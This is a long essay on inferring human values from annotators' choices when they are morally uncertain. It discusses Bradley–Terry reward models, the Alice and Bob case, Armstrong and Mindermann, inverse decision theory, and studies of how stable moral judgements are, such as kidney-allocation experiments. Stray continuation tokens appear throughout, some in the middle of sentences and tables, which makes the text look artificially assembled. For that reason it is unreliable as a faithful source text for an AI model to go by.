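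In one test, the person chose doughnuts on two days out of three. A model that didn't account for temptation concluded that they preferred doughnuts and treated the third day's choice as noise. The richer model gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café, because the one café visit involved a detour that made little sense otherwise. Of 50 people shown the same three walks, 54 per cent judged that the person preferred the café. With a margin of error of seven points, that isn't a clear majority, but it shows that people don't simply count choices and assume the most frequent one is the favourite.

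The people in these experiments are uncertain about restaurants, not about what is right. The method would extend naturally to moral uncertainty by replacing beliefs about which restaurant is open with credences in welfare and autonomy. It would then try to explain an annotator's choices by those credences before attributing them to noise.

A model of this kind could also help a system generalize. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that people care about much more than their actions can demonstrate, so a system has to work out most of their values from a small sample. It proposes inferring some values from others, on the grounds that human values have a rational structure. If an annotator chose B because they think competent adults may take risks with their own lives, we can guess what they would say about a patient refusing surgery, which we couldn't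 do from their scores for the two replies alone.

The richer model requires someone to write down the views and the rule in advance, and a wrong list could be worse than modeling the person's choices as noisy. It is worth using only if it leads to different predictions or to different treatment of the person.

### When the stakes grow tenfold

Suppose the annotator settles each comparison by picking one moral view at random, welfare with probability 0.6 or autonomy with probability 0.4, and choosing the option that ranks higher on that view. A moral parliament would choose the same way if it used proportional chances voting and its delegates made no deals. As before, A is ahead by 10 on welfare and B is ahead by 10 on autonomy, so the annotator picks A in 60 per cent of trials.

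With β set to 1, the Bradley–Terry formula accounts for this with a score gap of

ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405

Now let every stake grow tenfold. The possible fall would be ten times as harmful and overriding the parent's refusal ten times as grave. To make a prediction, the designer needs some assumption about how scores depend on the details of a case. Barnett and colleagues use a common one, that the score is a weighted sum of an option's features, so that multiplying every feature by ten also multiplies the gap by ten. The gap becomes 4.05, and the predicted probability of choosing A is

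1/(1 + exp(−4.05)) = 0.98

The annotator still picks A 60 per cent of the time, and their credences and each view's verdict haven't changed. But the system is now almost certain what the annotator would choose, in the kind of case where a wrong decision would do the most harm.

The formula can also go wrong in the other direction. Suppose both views favour A, but each by only 1. An annotator who consults either view will pick A every time, but the designer might expect the choices to be much more evenly split. With the original stakes, A's expected lead of 2 corresponded to a fitted gap of 0.405. If scores are proportional to expected choiceworthiness, a lead of 1 corresponds to a gap of 0.203.

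| Case | Noisy optimizer's predicted rate of choosing A | Rate for an annotator who consults one view at random |
|---|---|---|
| Views disagree, each by 10 | 60% | 60% |
| Views disagree, each by 100 | 98% | 60% |
| Both views favour A by 1 | 55% | 100% |

With enough comparisons at each level of stakes, a designer could repair the fit by letting β vary. Setting β to 0.1 in the high-stakes cases brings the prediction back down to 60 per cent. But this treats the annotator as ten times less reliable when the decision matters ten times more. A system built on that assumption would give the least weight to the annotator's most serious judgements, even though the annotator was equally careful throughout.

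This test identifies people who switch between views, but not people who weigh their views against each other. An annotator who is uncertain about what is right might work out the expected choiceworthiness of each reply and make more mistakes when the totals are close. That annotator would produce exactly the figures in the noisy optimizer's column, because a noisy optimizer whose settled values matched those totals would behave identically.

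### Alice and Bob

An online discussion among AI alignment researchers centered on a pure case of this kind. Alice and Bob are both perfectly rational and make no mistakes. Alice wants to maximize her true utility function, which measures how good each outcome is, but she doesn't know which of several functions it is. She therefore gives each one a probability and maximizes their probability-weighted average. Bob is certain of his utility function, which is a weighted sum of the same functions, with weights that happen to equal Alice's probabilities.

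Suppose Alice has credence 0.6 in welfare and 0.4 in autonomy, while Bob gives the two values weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Alice and Bob always act alike, so no set of comparisons between replies can distinguish them. For the replies about the frail parent, both calculate that A leads by 2 and choose A. When the stakes grow tenfold, both calculate that A leads by 20.

But they need different kinds of help. If a system found a decisive argument that only autonomy matters in cases like this one, Alice would want it to choose B, since autonomy would turn out to be what she had cared about all along. Bob would not, because he values both safety and autonomy for their own sake, and the argument gives him no reason to care less about safety. A system that mistook Alice for Bob would keep protecting the parent even after finding the argument, while the opposite mistake would lead it to disregard safety,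 which Bob still values.

One objection is that Alice and Bob behave differently, because Alice will look for moral information and Bob won't. The objection is right, and we can calculate how much the information is worth to her. Say that on each view the better reply is worth 10 and the other is worth 0. If Alice chooses A now, she can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she first learns which view is correct, she can expect 10, so she should be willing to give up as much as 4 to find out. For Bob, A is worth 6 whatever he learns about ethics, so he should give up nothing for the information.

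The Alice and Bob example was meant to exclude this. Alice's information stays the same while the system observes her, and she isn't trying to get more, perhaps because she can't. If nobody within reach knows the answer, her behaviour doesn't depend on how much she would like to know it. The forum post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* makes a related point. The idea that an agent unsure of its own values will act cautiously until it knows more assumes that the agent expects to learn something. The example's author admitted that practical cases may not be like Alice's, but argued that the problem arises even if only one aspect of a person's values is beyond further inquiry.

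Another reply was that a system could predict how Alice would respond to a moral argument without seeing her hear one. Even watching her eat breakfast reveals something about how her brain works, and a clever enough observer could use this to predict what she would do in other situations. On this view, the difficulty appears only if we restrict the system severely, for example by letting it see only her choices. The system would also have a reason to put Alice in situations where she learns moral facts, because it is unsure how she would respond. The author found this reply confusing but didn't claim it was wrong. The approach would require modelling Alice as a physical system, which is a much bigger task than working out which goals would explain her choices.

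A third participant thought the problem might disappear if the system could talk to Alice. If the system has no new moral information, it should maximize the average of her possible utility functions, just as she does. If it finds some, it can tell her and see what she decides. The participant thought the harder problem was that real people handle moral uncertainty imperfectly. If Alice weighs her views badly, the system should not act on the weights that explain her choices.

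These replies are convincing for an assistant that lives alongside someone and can ask questions, but they help much less with the training data behind today's chatbots, where the severe restriction is normal. A reward model is trained on which reply the annotator chose, with no record of whether they would have liked to hear more arguments first. The source of the example concludes that people are like Alice on some points and like Bob on others, and that sorting out which will require dealing with moral uncertainty explicitly. Theisen's psychological studies suggest that this sorting won't be easy. Most participants didn't think they were missing a moral fact, which makes them sound like Bob, but they did want to learn more about their own views, as Alice would.

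### Watching someone learn

Observing Alice and Bob over time might help to tell them apart, since Alice may change her mind and Bob has nothing to learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* works out what a system can infer from someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a film fan who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. What the system can infer depends on how the person learns.

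If we know only that the person's average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero, the system can learn which option is best by assuming it is the one the person chose last. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much better that option is. If we know instead that the person gradually becomes a noisy optimizer with a known β, the system can find the scores that would produce the observed choice frequencies. These scores approach the true values, provided that the values add up to a known total. Lasting mistakes are useful here for the same reason that Barnett and colleagues found unreliable teachers useful.

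Both results assume that the person receives a reward after each choice and can learn from it. A film fan finds out within two hours whether they enjoyed the film. The annotator who chose A never gets such a signal about whether safety mattered more than autonomy, so they may stay torn indefinitely. If they do change, it will be because of an argument or further reflection, and this model leaves out both.

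### Uncertainty that looks like indifference

Moral uncertainty can also resemble not caring. *Moral Encroachment under Moral Uncertainty* (Babic and Johnson King, 2023) shows this with a mathematical model of belief. A student tells her professor that a classmate sexually assaulted her. The professor knows that colleges in the state disciplined the accused in 70 of the 100 cases reported last year, but isn't sure whether it is worse to believe an innocent person guilty or to disbelieve a victim.

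In this model, the professor's starting belief depends on how morally bad each of the two errors is. A professor who is certain how much worse a false accusation is than the other error might start as though they had already seen 10 guilty people and 20 innocent ones. Adding the real cases, 70 guilty and 30 innocent, gives an estimate of (10 + 70)/(30 + 100), which Babic and Johnson King report as 0.61. When they make the professor modestly unsure about the 10 and the 20, the estimate rises to 0.64, and when they make the professor very unsure, it rises to 0.68. The less sure the professor is about how bad the errors are, the less that judgment affects the result, and the closer the estimate comes to the raw figure of 0.7.

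A person who sees no moral difference between the two errors also ends up at about 0.7. Babic and Johnson King call this person a jerk, and someone who won't rule out any view of the moral costs "morally spineless". The two reach nearly the same belief, even though the spineless professor may be agonizing over the student's case and the jerk is untroubled. Babic and Johnson King still consider a moderate amount of moral uncertainty reasonable. They find that distrust of the statistics has the opposite effect. When they assume some of the recorded cases were wrongly decided, the estimate for a modestly uncertain professor falls from 0.64 to 0.55.

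This calculation describes how beliefs respond to evidence. It doesn't measure what real people do, such as how often a torn annotator would click on A. But it does show that the problem with Alice and Bob also arises with people who don't weigh their values neatly. A system that observed only the two professors' estimates could conclude that neither cared which error they made, and it would be badly wrong about one of them.

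### Why more behaviour doesn't settle it

Alice and Bob are hard to tell apart even though we know that both are perfectly rational. We don't know this about real people, so there are far more possible explanations for their behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a reward function, which represents what they value, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour they produce together.

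Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward function at all is compatible with the behaviour, because there is always some planner that would turn it into that behaviour. The proof is very short. We can always suppose a planner that ignores the person's values and produces the observed behaviour regardless. If an annotator always chooses the reply that protects the parent, the possible explanations include these:

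- The annotator values the parent's safety and chooses well.
- The annotator values nothing and clicks on the safe reply out of blind habit.
- The annotator values making exactly these clicks, and is perfectly rational.
- The annotator wants the parent to come to harm, and always chooses the worst option by their own standards.

The last explanation is easy to see in the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula's predictions depend on β multiplied by the score gap, and reversing the sign of both leaves the product unchanged. Researchers avoid this ambiguity by requiring β to be positive, which assumes that people choose the option they value more over half the time. That assumption is very reasonable, but it doesn't come from the data.

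Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when they have too many, doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. The blind-habit explanation contains little more than a description of the behaviour, so it is about as simple as any explanation can be. The explanation with reversed values is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only adds a couple of minus signs.

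Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to state exactly how irrational the person is. In one well-known experiment, people's bids for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and more strongly for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include that difference and thousands like it. This part of the argument is less secure than the rest, because they offer it as a conjecture and their results on simplicity depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely.

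People nevertheless guess each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a sensible way to pursue it. They call these normative assumptions and think AI systems will need some too. The forum post *Figuring out what Alice wants* illustrates the need with a poker player who calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may be in love with him and expect to lose. We would normally assume the first because we know something about poker players in general.

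The noisy optimizer and the uncertain reasoner are both planners in this sense, and designers who pick one are making a normative assumption. More clicks can rule out particular versions of each, as the tenfold-stakes example shows, but the designers still have to choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann think a few modest assumptions might be enough to infer the rest from the data. It may be safest to allow for both models at once, as Evans and colleagues did when they let their system explain choices by a mix of noise, temptation and false beliefs. But the results of that approach still depend on prior assumptions, since their figure of 0.59 for the café rose when they assumed in advance that high levels of noise were less likely.

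## Estimating how much weight a person gives to rival moral views

A designer who models the annotator as an uncertain reasoner has to put numbers on the uncertainty, such as credences of 0.6 in welfare and 0.4 in autonomy. Annotators don't supply these numbers when they click on a reply, so the system has to infer them. A similar problem has a clean solution when people are unsure only of the facts.

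### Inverse decision theory

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) analyses inverse decision theory, which uses a person's yes-or-no decisions to infer how bad they consider one kind of mistake compared with another. Its main example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor might treat someone who isn't having one, or fail to treat someone who is. Only the relative badness, or loss, of these mistakes affects the doctor's choices, so we can set the loss for needless treatment at c and the loss for a missed heart attack at 1 − c, with c between 0 and 1. Correct decisions have zero loss.

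If the patient's test results imply a probability q of a heart attack, the average costs are

treating: (1 − q) × c

not treating: q × (1 − c)

The doctor's best rule is to treat whenever q, the probability of a heart attack, is at least c, because treating is then expected to be no worse than not treating. A doctor with a c of 0.2 treats anyone whose risk is at least 20 per cent, which means they consider a missed heart attack four times as bad as needless treatment.

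An observer who knows each patient's risk can estimate c by finding the risk at which the doctor starts treating. If the doctor sends home a patient with a risk of 18 per cent and treats one with a risk of 23 per cent, c is between 0.18 and 0.23. Obvious cases don't help, because a doctor whose c is 0.2 and a doctor whose c is 0.8 would both treat a patient who is certainly having a heart attack and send home one who certainly isn't. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if all the cases are obvious, no method can reliably estimate c from any number of decisions.

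They also work out how many decisions an observer needs. To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of missing by more, it is enough to observe

ln(2/δ)/(p_c × ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how many of the cases fall close to the doctor's threshold. If patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to get within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, the number rises to 738. No method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor.

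Barnett and colleagues could learn how far apart two options were only from unreliable teachers. In inverse decision theory, a doctor who never makes a mistake by their own standards still reveals the trade-off, because the facts are uncertain. The method also works for some doctors who reason badly, such as one who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which information the doctor ignores, the same number of decisions is enough. If the observer has to work this out, the number grows with 1/ε², where ε is the margin of error, so halving ε takes about four times as many. Laidlaw and Russell consider this kind of error more realistic than random noise, because doctors don't randomly refuse to treat obvious heart attacks.

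The result depends on strong assumptions. The observer must know the probability in each case, and the doctor must minimize expected loss using that same probability. The full facts must also determine a correct decision. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that observers rarely know the probabilities exactly, though they can often estimate them from data, and that people don't always choose as expected utility theory requires.

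### When the uncertainty is moral

With the frail parent, the annotator's credence in welfare takes the place of the risk of a heart attack. An observer can learn from hospital records how often patients with certain symptoms are having a heart attack, but there are no records of how often welfare matters more than autonomy. The observer therefore knows neither the annotator's credences nor how much the annotator thinks is at stake on each view, and the annotator's choices depend only on the two combined.

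Suppose the annotator maximizes expected choiceworthiness, with credence p in welfare, and counts each unit of autonomy as k units of welfare. They choose reply A, which puts safety first, as long as

p × (welfare's gap) > (1 − p) × k × (autonomy's gap)

They switch to reply B once autonomy's gap, divided by welfare's, exceeds p/(1 − p) divided by k. The quantity p/(1 − p) is the odds that the annotator gives to welfare. An observer who varies the gaps can locate the switch very precisely, but many combinations of p and k put it in the same place:

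| Credence in welfare | Value of one unit of autonomy, in units of welfare | Switches to B when autonomy's gap exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 × welfare's |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.5 × welfare's |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 × welfare's |
| 0.9 | 6 | 1.5 × welfare's |

An annotator who barely favours welfare over autonomy would make the same choices as one who is 90 per cent sure of welfare but thinks far more is at stake if autonomy is right.

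The same ambiguity can affect Laidlaw and Russell's method even when the observer knows all the facts. Suppose researchers vary the parent's risk of a bad fall and find that the annotator starts choosing A at a risk of one in three. The method would correctly estimate c at 0.33. But the annotator would have the same c with credence 0.6 in welfare and the view that overriding the refusal is half as bad as a fall, or with credence 0.75 and the view that the two are equally bad. The method measures the trade-off the annotator makes, which already includes any moral uncertainty.

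Economists have studied this problem for factual beliefs. Someone who pays a lot for flood insurance may think a flood likely, or may think they would need the money badly if one came. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) gives the general result that any belief that rules nothing out can explain exactly the same choices, if we rescale how much is at stake in each possible state of the world to match. In the moral case, the possible states are "welfare is right" and "autonomy is right".

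Assuming equal stakes gives the annotator in the table a credence of 0.6. This assumption can account for the annotator's choices, but that doesn't show that the annotator sees the stakes as equal. According to *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), beliefs remain unidentifiable even when an explanation of this kind fits the choices.

### When the difference matters

A system that only has to predict more choices of the same kind can ignore the ambiguity. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) makes this point about a wife's insurance choices, which every explanation that fits will predict equally well. Different explanations can still predict the same choices after the person learns something. Suppose a new argument triples the odds that each of the two annotators gives to autonomy. The first, who counts the units equally, goes from a credence of 0.6 in welfare to 0.33. The second,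 who counts autonomy's units double, goes from 0.75 to 0.5. Both now switch to B when autonomy's gap exceeds half of welfare's.

The difference matters when a system keeps one part of the explanation and changes the other. Suppose its designers decide that nobody has good grounds for favouring either view, so they set everyone's credence to 0.5 but keep each person's stakes. The system would now switch to B at a ratio of 1 for the first annotator and 0.5 for the second. If autonomy's gap is 0.8 times welfare's, it would choose A for the first and B for the second, although the two have always chosen alike. A moral parliament raises a similar problem, because its designers need to know whether to give welfare 60 seats or 75.

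### Asking people, or watching more choices

The obvious remedy is to ask annotators for their credences. Theisen and colleagues would need these credences for the test they planned. If an annotator reports a credence of 0.6 and switches at a ratio of 1.5, the observer can calculate that k is 1.

The estimate of the stakes is sensitive to errors in the reported credence of 0.6. If the true credence is 0.5, k is 0.67, and if it is 0.7, k is 1.56, more than twice as large. Theisen's studies also suggest that a report of 0.6 might express only how strongly people feel pulled towards welfare. That pull may already reflect the stakes, in which case multiplying it by the stakes would count them twice. *Identification of misreported beliefs* assumes that the person has an actual belief to find, which is less safe to assume about morality than about floods.

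A researcher could at least check whether a person's choices change with their reported credence as they should. Suppose an annotator reads a persuasive essay and raises their reported credence in welfare from 0.6 to 0.75. This doubles their reported odds on welfare, from 1.5 to 3. If the stakes haven't changed, the ratio at which they switch to B should double too. If it hardly moves, the report probably measures something else. Passing the test wouldn't prove the reports accurate, because reports that always overstated the odds by the same factor would also pass.

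Observing more choices doesn't help if the person maximizes expected choiceworthiness, because each new case only measures the same ratio again, whether it involves medicine, schools or prisons. We could put the two views on a common scale by assuming that a broken hip is equally bad on both, but that assumes an answer to the philosophical problem of comparing stakes across moral views. The annotator's choices couldn't show whether that answer is right.

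Observing more choices does help with people who follow certain other rules. For example, if an annotator picks a view at random, in proportion to their credences, the frequencies of their choices reveal those credences. Someone who always follows their favourite theory reveals only which theory that is. An observer should therefore check whether an annotator's choices change with the stakes before inferring a credence from them. If they do, the choices probably reflect a combination of the credence and the stakes.

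### Turning a population into credences

Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, avoided the problem by replacing the credences in the formula for expected choiceworthiness with the share of the population that adheres to each moral theory. They wanted to build an AI system that makes policy choices for a society whose members disagree about morality.

They estimated the shares with a latent class choice model, which assumes that the population consists of a few hidden groups, or classes, with different values. Within each class, an option's score is a weighted sum of its consequences, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns scores into choice probabilities. A fitting procedure then looks for the class sizes and weights that make the recorded choices most probable, without the researchers deciding in advance who belongs to which class.

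Their data came from a 2017 experiment in which 99 Dutch car commuters each said whether they supported or opposed 16 transport schemes, giving 1,584 choices. Every scheme raised or lowered four things: car tax by €300 a year, commuting time by 20 minutes per working day, serious injuries on the roads by 100 a year and deaths by five a year. The researchers settled on three classes:

| Class | Share | What mattered to its members |
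|---|---|---|
| Financially driven | 0.14 | car tax only |
| Want-it-alls | 0.65 | all four, above all serious injuries |
| Efficient | 0.22 | mainly travel time, then tax and injuries |

For the want-it-alls, the estimated weights make one death count about as much as 15 serious injuries. Martinho and colleagues stopped at three classes because more would have been hard to interpret, although a standard statistic that balances fit against complexity was still improving at four. A different number of classes would have produced different "credences".

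Martinho and colleagues then compared a "morally uncertain" AI system, which used all three classes, with a "morally certain" one that fitted a single set of weights to everyone. The two systems ranked the original 16 schemes in the same order. Among 5,000 randomly generated pairs of policies, they disagreed on 85, and in those pairs each system rated the two policies almost equally. Martinho and colleagues take the 85 disagreements as a hint that moral uncertainty matters.

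The number is low because averaging several weighted sums produces another weighted sum, so the uncertain system acts as though it had one settled set of values, like Bob in the example of Alice and Bob. With the published class weights, the averages are about 1.21 for tax, 0.61 for time, 1.44 for injuries and 1.07 for deaths. The supplement to *Computer Says I Don’t Know* gives the certain system's weights as 0.98, 0.52, 1.11 and 0.79. The uncertain system's weights are all larger, but the proportions are similar, and only the proportions affect which of two policies scores higher.

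The class shares are also poor evidence of what any individual believes, because they measure how far people disagree with each other. Suppose all 99 commuters were identical, each dividing their credence between the three outlooks in the proportions found and maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Apart from random error, they would all choose alike, and the method would find a single class. If each commuter were instead certain of one outlook, the method would find the three classes, and the system would count as morally uncertain even though no commuter was. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) also separates moral uncertainty, which it treats as competing views within one person, from public disagreement.

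Even as voting weights, the shares don't fully determine each class's influence. The choice formula measures scores relative to random error, so a class whose members answer more consistently gets larger scores. If one class answered twice as consistently as another, its scores would be twice as large, giving each member twice the influence. This would treat consistency as a measure of moral stakes, which is hard to justify. It is also unclear whether all three classes hold moral views. The commuters were judging schemes that would change their own tax bills and journeys, and the financially driven class may simply have wanted to pay less.

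### Recent work on individuals

Later research has mostly continued to interpret credences as describing a population. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, treat them as a proxy for the share of a group that supports each theory, while noting that they could also express one person's confidence. They let credences vary with the situation. In their example, a firefighting robot in a blockaded country can save either an unconscious patient or a store of scarce insulin. It starts with credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a duty-based view, but has too little time to predict whether the blockade will last. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply utilitarianism's credence by 0.1 for the insulin option, and rescale so that the credences sum to one. Utilitarianism's credence drops to 0.13 for that option and stays at 0.6 for saving the patient.

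If a robot uses different credences for different options, it can choose an option that every theory ranks lower. In one of Szabo and Modgil's examples, two theories both rank the insulin above the patient, but the robot's totals are 2.2 for the insulin and 2.61 for the patient, so it saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the combined figures. A simpler explanation is that the robot is unsure of the facts. A utilitarian who doubts that the insulin will be needed can lower the value of saving it without becoming less utilitarian. The proposal is still a useful warning for anyone estimating an annotator's credences, because a weight inferred from cases with confident medical predictions may not apply when the annotator distrusts the prediction.

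Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, also learn from the spread of answers across people. They asked 101 participants to blame, support or stay neutral about actions in 300 scenarios, then grouped scenarios that produced similar distributions. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger approaching his barn at night; 59 per cent of participants supported the action and 18 per cent blamed him. A system can learn from these answers that the case is contested, but not whether any participant was torn.

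A psychological model comes closer to measuring conflict within a person. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, gave participants 12 dilemmas in each of two sessions a week apart, and 787 people completed both. The dilemmas varied whether harming one person would save five others or bring only a trivial benefit, and whether the participant had to approve the harmful action or could step in to prevent it. The researchers' model includes a probability C that consequences drive a response and a probability N that a moral norm does. When the two conflict and the person notices, the model lets them either resolve the conflict or skip the dilemma. If they resolve it, consequences win with probability

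C/(C + N)

With a C of 0.45 and an N of 0.3, consequences win 60 per cent of the time. That figure depends on the stakes as well as the person's credence in utilitarianism, so it can't be read as a credence of 0.6. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer estimate C separately for large and small benefits, sensibly, because saving five lives should sway people more than sparing someone mild discomfort. A high C could therefore come from strong belief in utilitarianism or from weaker belief combined with high stakes. Their model describes which consideration wins, without separating how strongly a person believes in a moral view from how much is at stake.

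### How people reason about kidneys

All these methods assume that people have weights for a system to find. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, tested this by asking people to explain their choices. They interviewed 20 members of the American public, who imagined serving on a hospital committee that decides who should receive donated kidneys. Participants said which facts about patients should count, then made three choices, each between two patients. The profiles listed expected years of life gained, number of dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, time on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

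Most participants drew on several values at once, and conflicts between them, such as long-term benefit against urgent need, made the decisions feel harder. In this they resemble the annotator torn between welfare and autonomy. But many didn't weigh these values the way the formulas assume. Half used thresholds or otherwise transformed the information. One treated having dependents as yes-or-no because a parent's death would cause enormous suffering whether one child or two were left behind. Others started to count time on the waiting list only after about five years, when they thought staying on dialysis became seriously dangerous.

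Some participants ranked the considerations instead of trading them off. One looked first at years of life gained and considered dependents only if the patients were close on that measure. For this person, no number of dependents may make up for a large difference in life expectancy. A system that fits weighted sums to their choices will still produce an exchange rate between the two, but that rate will depend heavily on which pairs of patients the person compared. Other participants gave points for each advantage and added them up, which is much closer to the standard model, though they too sometimes used a single consideration to break a tie.

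How much weight participants gave one fact also depended on other facts. Two said that dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. One gave more weight to time on the waiting list in the third comparison than in the second, because the patients in the third were more alike in other respects. A model with a fixed weight for each feature can't represent this. A model with a single credence for each moral view couldn't either, if the views apply only under certain conditions.

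When the interviewers described five possible strategies, many participants said that assigning weights to the features and adding them up best matched their own thinking. But they could say only which features mattered more, and couldn't give precise weights. This counts against asking annotators for numbers such as a credence of 0.6 or an exchange rate of 2. Many people may be able to honestly report only a ranking of considerations, and if pressed for a number, they could give one that suggests more precision than their thinking had.

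Twenty interviews are too few to show how common each strategy is, and people's explanations may not match what drove their choices. Keswani and colleagues found that participants often mixed up how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. But the interviews do show reasoning that a record of clicks would miss. Six participants expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgements, and some said that more information about the patients might change their answers. Four changed their minds during the interview about whether a factor mattered at all. One of them had dismissed working hours as irrelevant, but began to count them while comparing two patients because they seemed to indicate quality of life after the transplant.

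## Inconsistent answers from the same person

In the kidney interviews, four participants changed their minds about a factor while still talking. Such changes seldom appear in training data because annotators usually see each comparison only once. Researchers have to ask the same person the same question again to find out how steady moral answers are, and several groups have done so. Their results bear on whether a designer should discard inconsistent answers as noise or treat them as evidence that the person is uncertain.

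### Repeating the kidney question

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. They recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, and invited them to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of these were repeated in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled so that participants were less likely to recognize them. Many people dropped out, so the results cover only those who answered at least 300 questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

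The researchers designed three of the six repeated comparisons to be easy and three to be controversial. In one controversial comparison, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, but had no dependents and had waited only three. The second study produced these results:

| Repeated comparison | How answers split overall | Answers that matched the person's own usual choice |
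|---|---|---|
| Three uncontroversial ones | at least 99 to 1 | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| First controversial one | 63 to 37 | 85.8% |
| Second controversial one (described above) | 53 to 47 | 86.4% |
| Third controversial one | 72 to 28 | 87.9% |

In their summary, Boerstler and colleagues say that people changed their answers to controversial comparisons 10 to 18 per cent of the time, but their figures for individual comparisons run from 10 to 14 per cent. These rates measure how often people departed from their own usual choice, so they cannot exceed 50 per cent. They are also lower than the rate at which two answers from the same person would conflict in a dataset. If someone departs from their usual choice 14 per cent of the time, two of their answers picked at random will conflict about 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

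The second controversial comparison shows why inconsistency and disagreement need separate measurements. The answers split almost evenly overall, but most participants gave the same answer each time. A reward model trained on the pooled answers would assign the two patients nearly equal scores, although few participants were evenly torn between them. Consistency also varied widely among participants. Some split their answers to a controversial comparison evenly, while 5 of the 52 never changed an answer to any of the six comparisons.

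A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar rates. It analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, again with six repeated comparisons. This time the researchers varied how many facts favoured each patient. Participants changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average. They were most consistent when seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the facts were evenly balanced.

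### Difficulty rather than carelessness

The simplest explanation for these changes is inattention. Boerstler and colleagues excluded sessions in which someone failed an attention check, for example by giving the kidney to a patient whose life it would shorten by a decade. In the second study, they also made participants confirm every choice. Participants went back to change their answer in less than 2 per cent of trials on the repeated comparisons, so they rarely noticed a slip.

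People did not rush the answers that departed from their usual choice. On all three controversial comparisons in the second study, these answers took a median of eight seconds, compared with six for the others.

The amount of information doesn't explain why people changed their answers either. In one uncontroversial comparison, the patients differed on all five facts, as they did in the controversial ones, yet people gave the same answer 99 per cent of the time. Unlike in the controversial comparisons, there was little conflict between the facts, since nearly every one favoured the same patient.

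To measure difficulty, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's choices, scored both patients with it, and took the gap between the scores. Participants answered more consistently when the gap was wide (the correlation was 0.43 on the controversial comparisons). This result is partly circular because the repeated comparisons were among the choices used to fit the model, and inconsistent answers to a comparison themselves tend to shrink its fitted gap. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting each person's model only to the other comparisons, and they still found that people changed their answers more often when the gap was narrow.

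We would expect this pattern from a noisy optimizer, but it also fits someone torn between moral views. Two patients can have similar totals because they are alike in every respect, or because one would benefit much more and the other has much greater need. A Bradley–Terry model would assign the same small gap between the patients in both cases. A more informative experiment would compare how often people change their answers for each kind of pair.

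Boerstler and colleagues also mention that participants may have been indifferent between patients with similar totals and picked one at random. Someone who does this has a stable way of deciding even though their answers vary. The researchers point out that the patients do care about the result, so a system still needs to detect when the person it learned from had no preference.

### Changes that don't last

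Some inconsistency is welcome. If an annotator picks reply A, then switches to reply B after talking to a friend who cares for a frail parent, the second answer may be better. If it is, a system should learn from B and discard A.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) looked for changes of this kind by asking 288 people to judge the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart. In each dilemma, sacrificing one person would save five others, and participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the agent should do it. The second time, the researchers changed the characters' names to make the dilemmas harder to recognize. Participants changed 49 per cent of their ratings and reversed 14 per cent, moving from one side of the midpoint to the other. Reversals averaged 3.6 points, so most were more than small shifts around the midpoint.

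A third round a week later, with 241 of the participants, tested whether people had changed their minds for reasons. People who had reversed a rating between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing again, whereas someone who finds a good argument should change once and then keep the new rating. Only 16 per cent of participants reported that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflectiveness had little or no connection with who changed.

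Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that most changes were not due to reasons, though they acknowledge that people often don't know why they changed their minds. Their conclusion is evidence against treating the latest answer as the most considered one. It is still compatible with moral uncertainty, because someone who stays torn may go back and forth indefinitely without any new reason. For example, suppose an annotator learns nothing new between answers and each time consults welfare with probability 0.6 and autonomy with probability 0.4. If the two favour different answers, the annotator would contradict their previous answer 48 per cent of the time.

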